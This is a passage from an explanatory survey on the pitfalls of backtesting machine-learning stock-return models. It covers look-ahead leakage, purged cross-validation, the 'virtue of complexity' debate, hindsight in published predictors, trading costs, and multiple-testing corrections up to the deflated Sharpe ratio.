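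Lai sees a related dilemma for networks without a built-in representation of time. A large window hides the order of events inside it, while a small one leaves too little data and makes overfitting more likely.

### What gets past the window

A correctly dated window guarantees that no parameter depends on returns from after the forecast date. Random K-fold validation, which allows such dependence, inflated the Sharpe ratio of Bhand and Joshi's XGBoost model.

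Rolling and expanding windows prevent look-ahead only in fitting the model. They don't stop features from using future data, as happened in the walk-forward tests of Zhang and colleagues, or stop an unmasked sequence model from using later months. They also don't affect which stocks are in the sample or whether anyone had discovered the predictors by then.

Rolling and expanding windows also can't prevent data snooping. If a researcher dislikes the result, changes the network and runs the test again, every forecast still uses only past data, but the researcher has used the test returns to help choose the network. In Kelly and colleagues' work, the transformer's Sharpe ratio rises from 3.8 with one block of layers to 4.6 with ten. This comparison is useful for understanding depth, but an investor in 1968 would not have known that ten blocks would do better.

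Automated searches make the problem worse. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe Minerva, a commercial platform that improves trading rules through simulated evolution. By default, it evolves 50 parameter sets over 20 generations, which takes about 1,000 evaluations. They note that even when the platform scores each candidate on held-out data, the winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of many noisy estimates.

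Even a single setting can be chosen with the same hindsight. One of the return-forecasting models discussed below uses a penalty of 1,000 throughout the sample, the value with the highest Sharpe ratio among those its designers tried. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, object that nobody could have chosen it in real time. When they instead set the penalty each month using only past data, the Sharpe ratio for 1931 to 2020 fell from 0.45 to 0.43, so hindsight added very little in this case.

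### When labels cross the boundary

The label is the outcome a model learns to predict. With daily data and a 20-day forecast, the label for day *t* is the return over days *t*+1 to *t*+20, so a training example dated before the day of the forecast may include returns from after that day.

Suppose the test period starts on day 1,001, with the first forecast made at the close of day 1,000. The label for day 980 covers days 981 to 1,000, so it is complete by then. The label for day 981 includes the return on day 1,001, which is in the test period. The researcher therefore has to drop the 20 training examples from day 981 to day 1,000, a step called purging.

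Without purging, the training sample might run to day 999, whose label is the return over days 1,000 to 1,019. The first test forecast is for the return over days 1,001 to 1,020. These two returns share 19 of their 20 days, so their correlation is 0.95 if daily returns are independent. Slow-moving features, such as the return over the past year, will also be almost identical on days 999 and 1,000. A flexible model can then memorise the return that goes with a stock's features in training and predict it again when nearly the same features appear in the test.

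This mistake inflates a Sharpe ratio much more when the researcher refits often, even though frequent refitting usually makes a backtest more realistic. The overlap affects only the first 19 forecasts after each refit. With yearly refits that is under 8% of the test days, but with refits every 21 trading days it is 19 out of every 21.

Monthly studies mostly avoid the problem, because one-month labels sampled once a month don't overlap. The first training window of Kelly and colleagues uses characteristics from January 1963 to December 1967 and returns from February 1963 to January 1968. The first test return is for February 1968, so no training observations need to be purged.

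### Training on both sides of the test

Whether K-fold cross-validation groups data into consecutive blocks of time or at random, most of its tests use models trained on later data.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, as long as the forecast errors are uncorrelated and the relationship stays the same over time. When errors are uncorrelated, those in neighbouring months don't help predict the error in the held-out month. Labels that cover 20 days violate the first condition, because labels on neighbouring days share most of their returns and so have correlated errors. Changing markets violate the second.

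Whether cross-validation causes look-ahead leakage also depends on how the researcher uses it. Kelly and colleagues choose the penalty for their linear models by leaving out one observation at a time within the 60-month training window. Some of those checks train on later months to predict earlier ones, but all 60 months are already in the past when the investor trades. A poor choice of penalty might make the forecast worse, but it can't leak information from the test month. A Sharpe ratio calculated from the cross-validated forecasts themselves would involve look-ahead, because some of those forecasts use data from later months.

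When training data also come from after a test block, researchers purge around every test block and often add an embargo, a further gap after the block. Suppose the test returns run from day 1,001 to day 1,200. Training examples can resume at day 1,200 without overlapping labels, but a feature such as the average return over the past 60 days still contains a test return until day 1,259. Volatility just after the block will also resemble volatility inside it. An embargo drops some or all of the affected examples.

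Combinatorial purged cross-validation tests on every possible combination of a fixed number of blocks. With six blocks and two held out each time, there are 15 ways to split the data. Each block is in the test set five times, so the results can be joined into five complete histories, whereas a walk-forward test produces one. This gives the researcher a range of Sharpe ratios, which helps guard against relying on a single lucky history. However, the five histories cover the same years and market events, so they are far from independent.

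Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared the two approaches, along with ordinary and purged K-fold, on simulated markets. They favoured the combinatorial method, which had the lowest probability of backtest overfitting. This measures how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the data does worse than the median strategy on the rest. The walk-forward test was weaker at preventing false discoveries, and its results varied more over time.

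That makes the combinatorial method better for deciding whether to trust a strategy, at least in markets like the simulated ones, but it does not produce a Sharpe ratio that anyone could have earned. Of the 15 splits, only the one that tests on the last two blocks trains entirely on earlier data. In the other 14, the training data includes periods after some of the test dates, and purging removes only the overlap at the edges. A backtest meant to show what an investor could have earned still has to walk forward.

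### Twelve months and 12,000 predictors

The best-known dispute about window length concerns a model trained on one year of data. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that forecasts and Sharpe ratios generally improve as a model gains parameters, even when it has far more parameters than observations. This contradicts the usual advice to keep return models small.

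Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, re-examined the most striking version. The model forecasts next month's excess return on the US stock market from 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio and last month's return. It multiplies these variables by random weights and takes sines and cosines of the results to produce 12,000 "random Fourier features", then fits a regression to the last 12 months. With 1,000 features per observation, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 12 returns perfectly, and the model picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The investor holds the market in proportion to the forecast.

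This strategy beat the market after adjusting for risk. In Nagel's replication, it has an information ratio of 0.26 and a t-statistic of 2.4. These are slightly below the original figures because Nagel did not rescale returns by their recent volatility, a step that can create a little false predictability. The result is surprising because variables like the dividend-price ratio move slowly, and economists had assumed that learning anything from them takes decades of data.

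Nagel's explanation begins with algebra. When a regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. Here that means the last 12 monthly returns. With so many random features, the weight on each past month depends mainly on how closely that month's 15 variables resemble today's, and the measure of similarity is close to

$$k = \exp\left(-2\,D^2\right),$$

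where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of variables. A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14.

Slow-moving variables have recent values close to their current ones, so recent returns get the largest weights. The strategy therefore buys after the market has risen. In turbulent times the variables move further each month. If all the distances double, the similarities fall to 0.14 and almost zero, the weights shrink, and the strategy takes smaller positions. The model behaves like a momentum strategy that cuts back when volatility is high, regardless of the returns in the window.

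Nagel checked this by building that strategy. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the recent variance of the 15 variables. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, higher than the 12,000-feature model's. After Nagel controlled for it, that model's extra return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic dropped from 2.4 to 0.9.

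In the most damaging test, Nagel altered the historical returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but the regression kept buying after rises and lost money. In another test, he scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their slow movement and changing volatility, and the model performed nearly as well as before. Windows of 60 and 120 months also produced volatility-timed momentum.

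Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the last 12 months. Their version of the model differs from the original because it includes an intercept, which lets the regression fall back on that average. These are the annual Sharpe ratios with 12-month windows:

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
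| 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, fixed penalty | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen each month | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Nagel's volatility-timed momentum | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Both the complex models and the 12-month average beat the market before 1975 and trailed it afterwards. With 46 years of data, the standard error of each later ratio is about 0.15, so the shortfall against the market isn't decisive. The similarity between the complex models and the average is more informative, as their returns have correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 over the full period. When the penalty was tuned, the largest available value was selected in 48% of months, which leaves the 12,000 features with almost no effect.

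Guo and colleagues also gave the model predictors from randomly chosen other dates while leaving the returns in place. Across 100 such runs, the Sharpe ratio with the real predictors ranked only at the 33rd percentile, so about two-thirds of the runs with predictors from the wrong dates did better.

Forecasts can improve with complexity even if the predictors are worthless. In a standard theoretical case that Guo and colleagues cite, a regression without a penalty on useless predictors adds a squared error of

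$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1},$$

where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of returns and γ, which must exceed 1, is the number of features per observation. With two features per observation the regression doubles the squared error. With 1,000 it adds 0.1%. The error falls steadily as features are added, but only because the forecast is drifting back to the plain average. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that the extra features have found anything. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) repeats the 12-month design with only 600 features, on the ground that the gains disappear beyond about 50 per observation.

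In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or empirical findings. They argue that critics need to distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, and that any model can learn only so much from a small sample. According to Guo and colleagues, Malamud and Kelly also think that strategies based on the predictors' volatility summarize the model better than momentum does.

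Even if the reply is right about the theory, that does not validate the 12-month result. Nagel's tests undermine the claim that this model learned from its 12 observations, and the reversed-returns test is hard to rebut. The tests do not show that large models fail when they have enough data. The critics disagree about whether volatility timing adds anything to the 12-month average, and their samples are too short to settle the question.

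The idea has also not generalized well so far. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2025) applied the same random features to exchange rates with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, and found only modest gains in particular cases.

Stock-level models are less exposed to this problem, because a five-year window holds data on thousands of companies instead of 60 monthly returns on one index. Nagel shows that the argument still partly applies. With 12 months of data, the closest match to a stock today is usually the same stock a few months ago, so the portfolio again leans towards momentum. But the model can also learn from other stocks with similar characteristics, so it may need fewer years of data.

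None of this involves leakage, because every position in the 12-month strategy used only past data and an investor could have taken it. But the window accounted for much of the performance that readers credited to the model, so its length is a choice that affects results, like the penalty or the number of layers. Lai tried four window lengths for the transformers, from 102 to 408 months, and kept the shortest, linking this to the short texts that transformers were first designed for. That was ordinary tuning if the comparison used only the years before 2013, but if it used the test years, each length was another trial on the test data.

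## Were the predictors chosen with hindsight, and what is left without it?

The choice of which characteristics a model may use can rely on hindsight even when every value is point-in-time. Researchers take most of their predictors from academic journals, which usually publish a characteristic because it predicted returns. A model that forecasts 1987 returns may therefore use a characteristic that was first published in 2003, and was published partly because it had predicted returns between 1987 and 2002.

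This is data snooping even if an investor in 1987 could have calculated the characteristic, because the test returns helped to choose it.

*The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) lists the years of data behind the original study of each characteristic. In a test that runs from 1987 to 2016, like that of Gu and colleagues, the overlap can be large:

| Characteristic | Years in the original study | Overlap with a 1987–2016 test |
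|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 1979–1993 | 7 years |
| Firm age | 1965–2001 | 15 years |
| Net operating assets | 1964–2002 | 16 years |
| Net stock issues | 1970–2003 | 17 years |
| Mispricing factor (management) | 1967–2013 | 27 years |
| Five highest daily returns, scaled by volatility | 1925–2015 | 29 years |

Gu and colleagues used a different list of characteristics, but it comes from the same literature.

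### How ten flukes can pass a walk-forward test

Suppose ten signals are useless and unrelated to one another, but each happened to reach a t-statistic of 2 over the forty years from 1963 to 2002. That is about the conventional threshold for a significant result, although some researchers want new factors to clear a higher one. The t-statistic of an average return is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so each signal had a Sharpe ratio of 2/√40, or 0.32. Spreading the money evenly over all ten gives

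$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{40}} \times \sqrt{10} = 1.0.$$

A researcher now trains a model on 1963 to 1986 and tests it on 1987 to 2002. On average the luck is spread evenly over the forty years, so the signals look useful in the training years, the model learns which way to trade them, and it has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 in the test. The walk-forward test does not detect the hindsight because every forecast uses only earlier data. From 2003 onwards the same model would earn nothing.

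Combining signals that did well in the same sample can greatly overstate the result, because each may have worked only by chance. *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, by Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, cites a 2016 paper by Robert Novy-Marx for this point.

If journals published nothing but flukes, published predictors would earn nothing once the original data ended. In fact they keep earning, but less.

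### What happens after the original study

McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published predictors beyond the data in the original papers. Between the end of the original sample and publication, returns were 26% lower than in the sample. After publication, they were 58% lower.

McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the two dates to separate two causes of the fall in returns. Before publication, few investors know about the predictor, so a fall in that period mostly reflects luck in the original result. They therefore treat 26% as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

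By these estimates, a predictor that earned 1% a month in its original sample would earn 0.74% a month between the end of that sample and publication, and 0.42% afterwards. A backtest that uses the predictor throughout counts the full 1% a month for every test year inside the original sample. Most of that 1% was real, but an investor who learned about the predictor from the journal could have earned only 0.42%.

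These figures describe one predictor at a time. A machine-learning model combines dozens of them, and hindsight may matter more or less in combination.

### A universe of 18,113 signals

In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested how a model performs when it is given almost everything in company accounts instead of a list of proven predictors. They applied 76 transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 accounting variables. After they dropped combinations that made no sense or duplicated others, 18,113 signals remained. The sample covers 15,035 US stocks from 1963 to 2019, excluding financial companies and stocks priced below $1. They paired each year's accounts with returns from July of the next year, so that investors would have had time to read them.

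The main model is a set of boosted decision trees, and the alternatives are five neural networks with one to five hidden layers. The first round uses data from 1963 to 1974 for training and 1975 to 1986 for validation. Unlike Gu and colleagues, Li and colleagues then refit the chosen version on both periods, so the forecasts do not rely on old data alone. The test runs from 1987 to 2019, with a long-short decile portfolio rebalanced once a year.

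They then ran the same kinds of model on two lists of published predictors, the 94 characteristics behind the work of Gu and colleagues and a larger collection of 207. These are the annual Sharpe ratios before trading costs:

| Predictors | Forecast | Trees, equal weights | Trees, value weights | Networks, equal weights | Networks, value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,113 accounting signals | Annual | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.74–1.16 | 0.16–0.70 |
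| 94 published predictors | Monthly | 2.35 | 0.72 | 2.21–2.81 | 0.88–1.25 |
| 207 published predictors | Monthly | 3.64 | 1.25 | 3.29–3.57 | 1.29–1.75 |

For the tree models, the published predictors gave ratios at least twice as high as the 18,113 signals did. The programming does not explain the gap, because the same implementation matched or beat earlier studies on published predictors. Results for the 18,113 signals were similar with other training and validation years.

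### Feature engineering or hindsight?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to feature engineering, in which people select and design a model's inputs. They describe it as a form of inductive bias, a restriction that steers a learning algorithm towards some explanations over others. Trees choosing among 18,113 signals, with only 24 years of annual data in the first round, will pick many that fit the past by luck. Signals built from excise taxes and minority interests (the stakes that outside shareholders hold in subsidiaries) were among the most important in their model, though few analysts would have ranked them so highly.

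The strongest evidence for this view is a much simpler strategy that uses the same 18,113 signals. Li and colleagues form a long-short portfolio of stocks for each signal. Every year they rank the signals by the t-statistics of their past alphas, buy the portfolios of the top tenth and short those of the bottom tenth. This strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights. The accounts therefore contained plenty of useful information that the trees failed to extract.

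The ranking rule also involves some hindsight. A referee suggested it, and it came from a 2017 paper by Yan and Zheng, who had already found that ranking signals this way was profitable. Yan and Zheng's data must overlap with most of the test period. Li and colleagues also point out that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may not have had enough computing power. Li and colleagues needed machines with four terabytes of memory for their own neural networks.

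The comparison with published predictors has a more serious weakness. The universe models forecast returns a year ahead from accounting data alone, while the models with published predictors forecast returns a month ahead from inputs that include past returns and other market data. Short-term forecasts are usually more profitable before costs, regardless of who chose the predictors.

In an August 2023 study by Cakici and co-authors, eight models used the same 153 characteristics to make monthly and annual forecasts. According to CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting*, the monthly forecasts earned alphas of 10.2% to 19.2% a year before costs, and the annual ones 4.1% to 9.8%. The annual forecasts therefore earned about half the alpha of the monthly ones. In the work of Li and colleagues, the equal-weighted return of the trees falls from 3.57% a month with the 94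 predictors to 0.95% with the universe, a drop of 73%. The two studies measure profit differently, but the forecast horizon could explain a large part of that drop.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this mismatch, using trees to forecast one month ahead from each stock's monthly returns over the past ten years, excluding the latest month. The Sharpe ratio was 1.04 with equal weights and 0.46 with value weights. Including the latest month raised these to 1.77 and 0.66. Two earlier studies used carefully designed summaries of the past one or two years of returns. One reported 2.96 with equal weights and the other 0.78 with value weights, although both cover different years.

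Li and colleagues stress that a real-time investor could also have used those designed inputs, so good design improves a model without any knowledge of the future. The gap between the universe and the published predictors reflects the forecast horizon, design choices that were possible at the time, and knowledge that came later. Li and colleagues do not measure these separately, so the gap is an upper limit on what hindsight contributed in this setting.

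### Could an investor have found the same predictors in 1980?

Hindsight matters less if a simple search of the data would have produced an equally good list of predictors. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares 200 published predictors with 29,315 signals from such a search. The signals were built from 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts. Each signal is either one variable divided by another or the yearly change in one variable divided by the previous year's value of another.

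Chen and colleagues were more careful about hindsight than Li and colleagues, who took their signals from Yan and Zheng. Some of Yan and Zheng's 76 transformations reflect what the asset-pricing literature had already found useful. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using only two simple forms. An earlier version of their paper used Yan and Zheng's signals and reached similar results, so the effect of this hindsight seems to be small.

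One study matched each published predictor with signals found by data mining that had a t-statistic above 2 over the predictor's original sample period. It scaled every predictor and signal to earn 1% a month in that period. Afterwards, the published predictors kept 53% of that return and the mined signals 51%, so peer review, economic theory and editors' judgement together added 0.02 percentage points a month.

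Having a theoretical explanation did not help predictors hold up after the sample period either. Peer-reviewed papers attribute 18% of the predictors to risk and 59% to mispricing, and leave the rest unexplained. The predictors attributed to risk did worse after the sample period than the others.

Chen and colleagues also tested what an investor could have found in 1980, when journals had published only six of the predictors in their collection. They searched returns from 1963 to 1980 and looked at the accounting variables behind the highest t-statistics. The top twenty belonged to themes that academics wrote about years or decades later, including investment, share issues, debt issues, accruals (profits booked but not yet received in cash) and inventory growth. On average, the returns on these signals did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as before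 1981.

This eases the problem of the model "trained in 1980". An investor with the database, a computer and a simple threshold could have found much of what the literature later published, and would have profited from it for two decades. The predictors' returns in the 1980s and 1990s were not necessarily unattainable just because the predictors were published later.

Even though academics select predictors no better than a mechanical search does, not every backtest with published predictors is reliable. Published and mined signals both lose about half their return after the original sample ends, so a test that overlaps that sample still includes returns that were selected for being high.

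The size of this effect also seems to depend on which stocks the portfolio weights most heavily. Every June, Chen and colleagues sorted all 29,315 mined signals by their average return over the previous thirty years and recorded the next year's return. For the fifth of signals with the most negative returns, which an investor would trade in reverse, the return shrank by 17% with equal weights and by 57% with value weights.

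Chen and colleagues compare average returns signal by signal and don't report the Sharpe ratio of a model that combines the signals. The ranking rule of Li and colleagues provides some of that missing evidence. Its value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.17 is within the range of 0.72 to 1.25 that their models reached with 94 published predictors. Its monthly return was lower, 0.80% compared with 1.52% to 2.67%, but spreading money over thousands of signals also lowered the risk. Before costs, then, a Sharpe ratio around 1 did not require predictors chosen with hindsight.

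### Removing one advantage at a time

A more direct way to measure hindsight is to let a model use each predictor only after its publication. Azevedo and colleagues did this with 320 predictors and nine models: two linear models, four ordinary neural networks, two LSTMs, and an average of all the networks. They retrained the models every year on an expanding window. All portfolios were long-short and value-weighted, so very small companies had little influence.

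They began with a typical backtest, which uses all 320 predictors from 2000 onwards and ignores trading costs. They then excluded predictors that had not yet been published, dropped the years before 2005, and deducted trading costs, in that order. The first change left 137 predictors for the 2005 forecasts, and the list grew until 2016. They chose 2005 because trading had become cheaper, as US exchanges had switched from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001 and bid-ask spreads had narrowed.

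Dividing the t-statistics of the average returns by the square root of the number of years gives the annual Sharpe ratio at each step:

| | All predictors, 2000–2021 | Published predictors, 2000–2021 | Published predictors, 2005–2021 | After trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Two-layer network | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Four-layer network | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
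| One-layer LSTM | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Stock market | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, removing unpublished predictors lowers the ratio by 26% of its original value, the later start lowers it by 11%, and trading costs lower it by 15%. Azevedo and colleagues' headline figure of a 57% decline refers to monthly returns, which fall from 1.80% to 0.77%. They conclude that the later start causes the largest reduction, but in their table, removing unpublished predictors lowers monthly returns by more, 0.46 percentage points against 0.34.

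The 26% is the best available estimate of the effect of hindsight on a machine-learning Sharpe ratio, separate from costs and small companies. Part of it comes from removing information that some investors really had. The publication rule assumes that investors knew nothing about a predictor until a paper on it appeared, although working papers circulate for years before publication, and Chen and colleagues' search shows that investors could have found many of the predictors themselves. But the test starts in 2000, when journals had already published a large share of the predictors, and the Sharpe ratio would probably fall more in a test that started in 1987.

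The models also varied widely around the average. The two-layer network lost 60% of its Sharpe ratio at the first step, while the LSTM lost nothing. With about twenty years of returns, each ratio has a standard error of more than 0.2, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

After all three steps, the average model did worse than the stock market, although a long-short portfolio can still be worth holding beside the market because it moves differently. Only the two LSTMs had higher ratios than the market, 0.84 and 0.81. Azevedo and colleagues present them as evidence that sophisticated models remain profitable, but this evidence is weak because the LSTMs are the best two of nine models and their lead comes largely from the 2008–2009 financial crisis. They avoided the heavy losses that hit the linear models and the ordinary networks in 2009, but one episode isn't enough to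 tell whether they did so through skill or luck.

They also calculate that an investor who held six standard factors could have raised the Sharpe ratio after costs from 1.15 to 1.42 by putting 19% of the portfolio in the two-layer LSTM strategy. As the paper acknowledges, these weights would have worked best over the test period, so the 1.42 includes a different kind of hindsight. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) studies this problem for single predictors. A standard regression measures a strategy's alpha as if the investor had combined it with the market in the best proportions. Nobody knows what those proportions will be in the years after a strategy is published, so even an investor who pays no trading costs may fail to earn the alpha.

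### Very small companies

Very small companies can also account for much of a backtest's return. Without them, Gu and colleagues' best equal-weighted Sharpe ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.69. At the end of 2016, the dataset in *Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction* (2020) contained more than 3,100 US stocks worth less than $300 million, and over 1,300 of those were worth less than $50 million.

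When that study excluded companies of this size, the Sharpe ratio of an ordinary neural network dropped to 0.69, even though its information coefficient improved. Both can happen because profit also depends on the spread of returns across stocks, and small stocks vary the most. An investor can't recover the lost profit by putting more money into small stocks, because buying a large amount of a $50 million company pushes up its price. Zhu and Cai's review notes that a strategy that depends on such stocks can show strong equal-weighted returns and still support little capital.

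Esakia and Goltz (November 2025) tested the effects of hindsight, small companies and trading costs together. Using US data from 1963 to 2021, they compared a linear model with a three-layer neural network, and six well-known factors with the full set of 94 characteristics. A newsletter article on the paper, also titled *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, describes three settings. The standard setting resembles most academic backtests. The intermediate one drops very small companies and adds each characteristic only once it is public. The realistic one also accounts for trading costs, both when choosing stocks and when calculating returns. These costs are half the bid-ask spread, averaged over each month (LeCompte, *Realistic Machine Learning Stock Portfolio Performance*).

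The neural network with all 94 characteristics earned 3.63% a month in the standard setting and 0.79% in the realistic one. Swedroe (2026), in *Machine Learning in Investing*, puts the return after the first step at about 1.45%. That step removed about 60% of the original return, and costs removed another 18%. Sharpe ratios could fall by more or less than these average returns, because excluding small companies also changes the portfolio's risk.

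The first step combines the effects of hindsight and small companies, but they can be roughly separated. Azevedo and colleagues found that the publication rule cut monthly returns by about a quarter. The same cut here would lower the return from 3.63% to about 2.70%, a drop of about 0.9 points. Excluding small companies would then account for the remaining drop to 1.45%, about 1.25 points. The two studies cover different years and weight their portfolios differently, so this shows only which effect is probably larger.

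Some predictors lose their value as the test becomes more realistic. According to Swedroe, company size added 0.48 points a month in the standard setting but reduced performance once the smallest companies were excluded. Short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's losers to recover, added 0.41 points in the standard setting and 0.03 after costs. With all 94 characteristics, the neural network's advantage over the linear model shrank to about 0.40 points a month in the intermediate setting. Using 94 characteristics instead of six still added about 0.70 points under realistic conditions, down from 1.20.

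This last result fits Li and colleagues' finding that the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of algorithm. It also shows that most of the gain from a rich set of predictors does not come from hindsight, because Esakia and Goltz include each predictor only once it is public.

### What trading costs leave

Trading costs reduce returns more when the predictors change quickly. Li and colleagues' accounting model turned over 14% of its portfolio a month. After costs, it earned 0.73% a month with equal weights and 0.25% with value weights. Their past-return model turned over more than 100% a month and lost 0.97% a month after costs with equal weights and 0.29% with value weights. But the accounting model also depended on smaller companies. Among companies larger than the median, its value-weighted return was 0.27% a month before costs, which was not statistically distinguishable from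 zero.

Results for simpler strategies are also weak. Chen and Velikov (2022), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, adjusted 204 published strategies for bid-ask spreads, publication effects and modern trading conditions. According to an earlier draft by Azevedo and colleagues, the average strategy then earned almost nothing, the strongest earned about 0.10% a month, and simple combinations of all 204 earned about 0.20%. Machine-learning models did much better, averaging 0.77% under similar restrictions.

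Avramov, Cheng and Metzker argued in 2022 that the profits of machine-learning strategies come mainly from stocks that are hard to trade and from periods when trading against mispricing is difficult, and that high turnover reduces them further. Azevedo and colleagues accept that the models favour such stocks but dispute the conclusion, because value weighting limits those stocks' influence and trading has become much cheaper. They estimate trading costs of 0.19% to 0.27% a month, but this covers only the bid-ask spread. Large investors would also bear the cost of moving prices and of borrowing the shares they sell short.

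To test the argument, Azevedo and colleagues excluded the smallest fifth of companies. The average return after costs fell from 0.77% to about 0.63% a month, so most of their portfolios' profit came from larger companies. Excluding the 30% of stocks with the highest recent trading costs lowered the return by 0.09 percentage points. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker's warning therefore applies mainly to equal-weighted portfolios and to earlier decades, which include most of the test years behind the highest published Sharpe ratios.

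The models in these studies learn to forecast returns without regard to trading costs. Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning and the implementable efficient frontier*, argue that this pushes models towards short-lived patterns in small stocks, so they build trading costs into the choice of portfolio. Esakia and Goltz tested similar cost-aware strategies, which cut trading costs by 66% to 72% but turnover by only 25% to 40%, so the trades they avoided were mostly expensive ones. Subtracting costs from the return of a strategy that ignored them can therefore understate what an investor could earn, just as the return before costs overstates it.

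## How is a Sharpe ratio corrected for the number of models tried?

To correct a Sharpe ratio for the number of models tried, researchers can calculate how high the best Sharpe ratio among that many worthless models would be by chance, and check whether the reported one is higher. Most corrections for data snooping are versions of this comparison. Researchers can't subtract luck from a return as they do trading costs, because nobody knows how much of a particular result was luck.

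### Sorting on what already worked

Snooping can bias a test even when nobody has searched through models. *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1990) studied tests that group stocks into portfolios by a characteristic, such as market value, chosen because it already appeared to matter in the data. The paper showed with calculations, simulations and two real examples that the bias can be substantial.

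Grouping stocks magnifies the problem because averaging cancels their separate errors but not the chance pattern that made the characteristic look attractive. Suppose 1,000 stocks all have a true alpha of zero, and their estimated alphas differ only through independent errors. If a researcher compares 100 worthless characteristics with these estimates and keeps the one with the highest correlation, that correlation will typically be about 0.08.

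That correlation is too weak to see on a plot. But suppose the researcher forms a long-short portfolio from the top and bottom tenths of stocks by that characteristic. The top tenth lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean of the characteristic, so its average estimated alpha is 0.08 × 1.75 = 0.14, measured in standard errors of a single stock's alpha. The bottom tenth's average is −0.14, so the difference is 0.28. With 100 stocks on each side, the standard error of that difference is √(2/100), or 0.14. The portfolio therefore has a t-statistic of about 2, although no stock has any true alpha.

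### The best of many worthless models

Suppose a researcher tests $N$ models on the same $Y$ years of data, that every model has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and that their returns are unrelated. Each measured annual Sharpe ratio is then roughly normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{Y}$.

The best of $N$ draws usually lies near the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds, which is $\Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its average is a little higher, because the best draw is occasionally far above that level. Extreme-value theory gives the approximation

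$$E[\text{best}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Y}}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

where $c \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $e \approx 2.718$. For 100 models the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. Over ten years, this makes the expected best ratio 2.53 × 0.316 = 0.80.

| Worthless models tried | Expected best ratio, 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
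|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) gives a cruder rule for a researcher who keeps the most extreme result in either direction. It puts the best of $K$ trials at about $\sqrt{2\ln(2K)}$ standard errors from zero. By either formula, the best ratio grows slowly with the number of trials, so a researcher who knows that number only to an order of magnitude can still make a useful correction.

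Gu and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over thirty years, which is about seven standard errors above zero. Someone would have to try more than a trillion unrelated, worthless models to get such a ratio by luck, so choosing among models cannot explain it. The formula does not account for hindsight in the list of predictors.

The formula also gives a minimum length for a backtest. According to Santoni and colleagues, the usual approximation in years is $2\ln N$ divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio that the expected best of $N$ worthless models must stay below. If that limit is 1, the data must cover about 9.2 years for 100 models and 13.8 years for 1,000.

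### The deflated Sharpe ratio

In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado turned this benchmark into a test, the deflated Sharpe ratio:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(S - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3 S + \frac{g_4 - 1}{4}S^2}}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the chosen model's Sharpe ratio per period, $S_0$ is the expected best ratio among the worthless trials, and $T$ is the number of periods. The denominator adjusts the standard error for non-normal returns, using their skewness $g_3$ (negative when large losses are more common than large gains) and kurtosis $g_4$ (3 for a normal distribution, and higher when extreme returns are more frequent).

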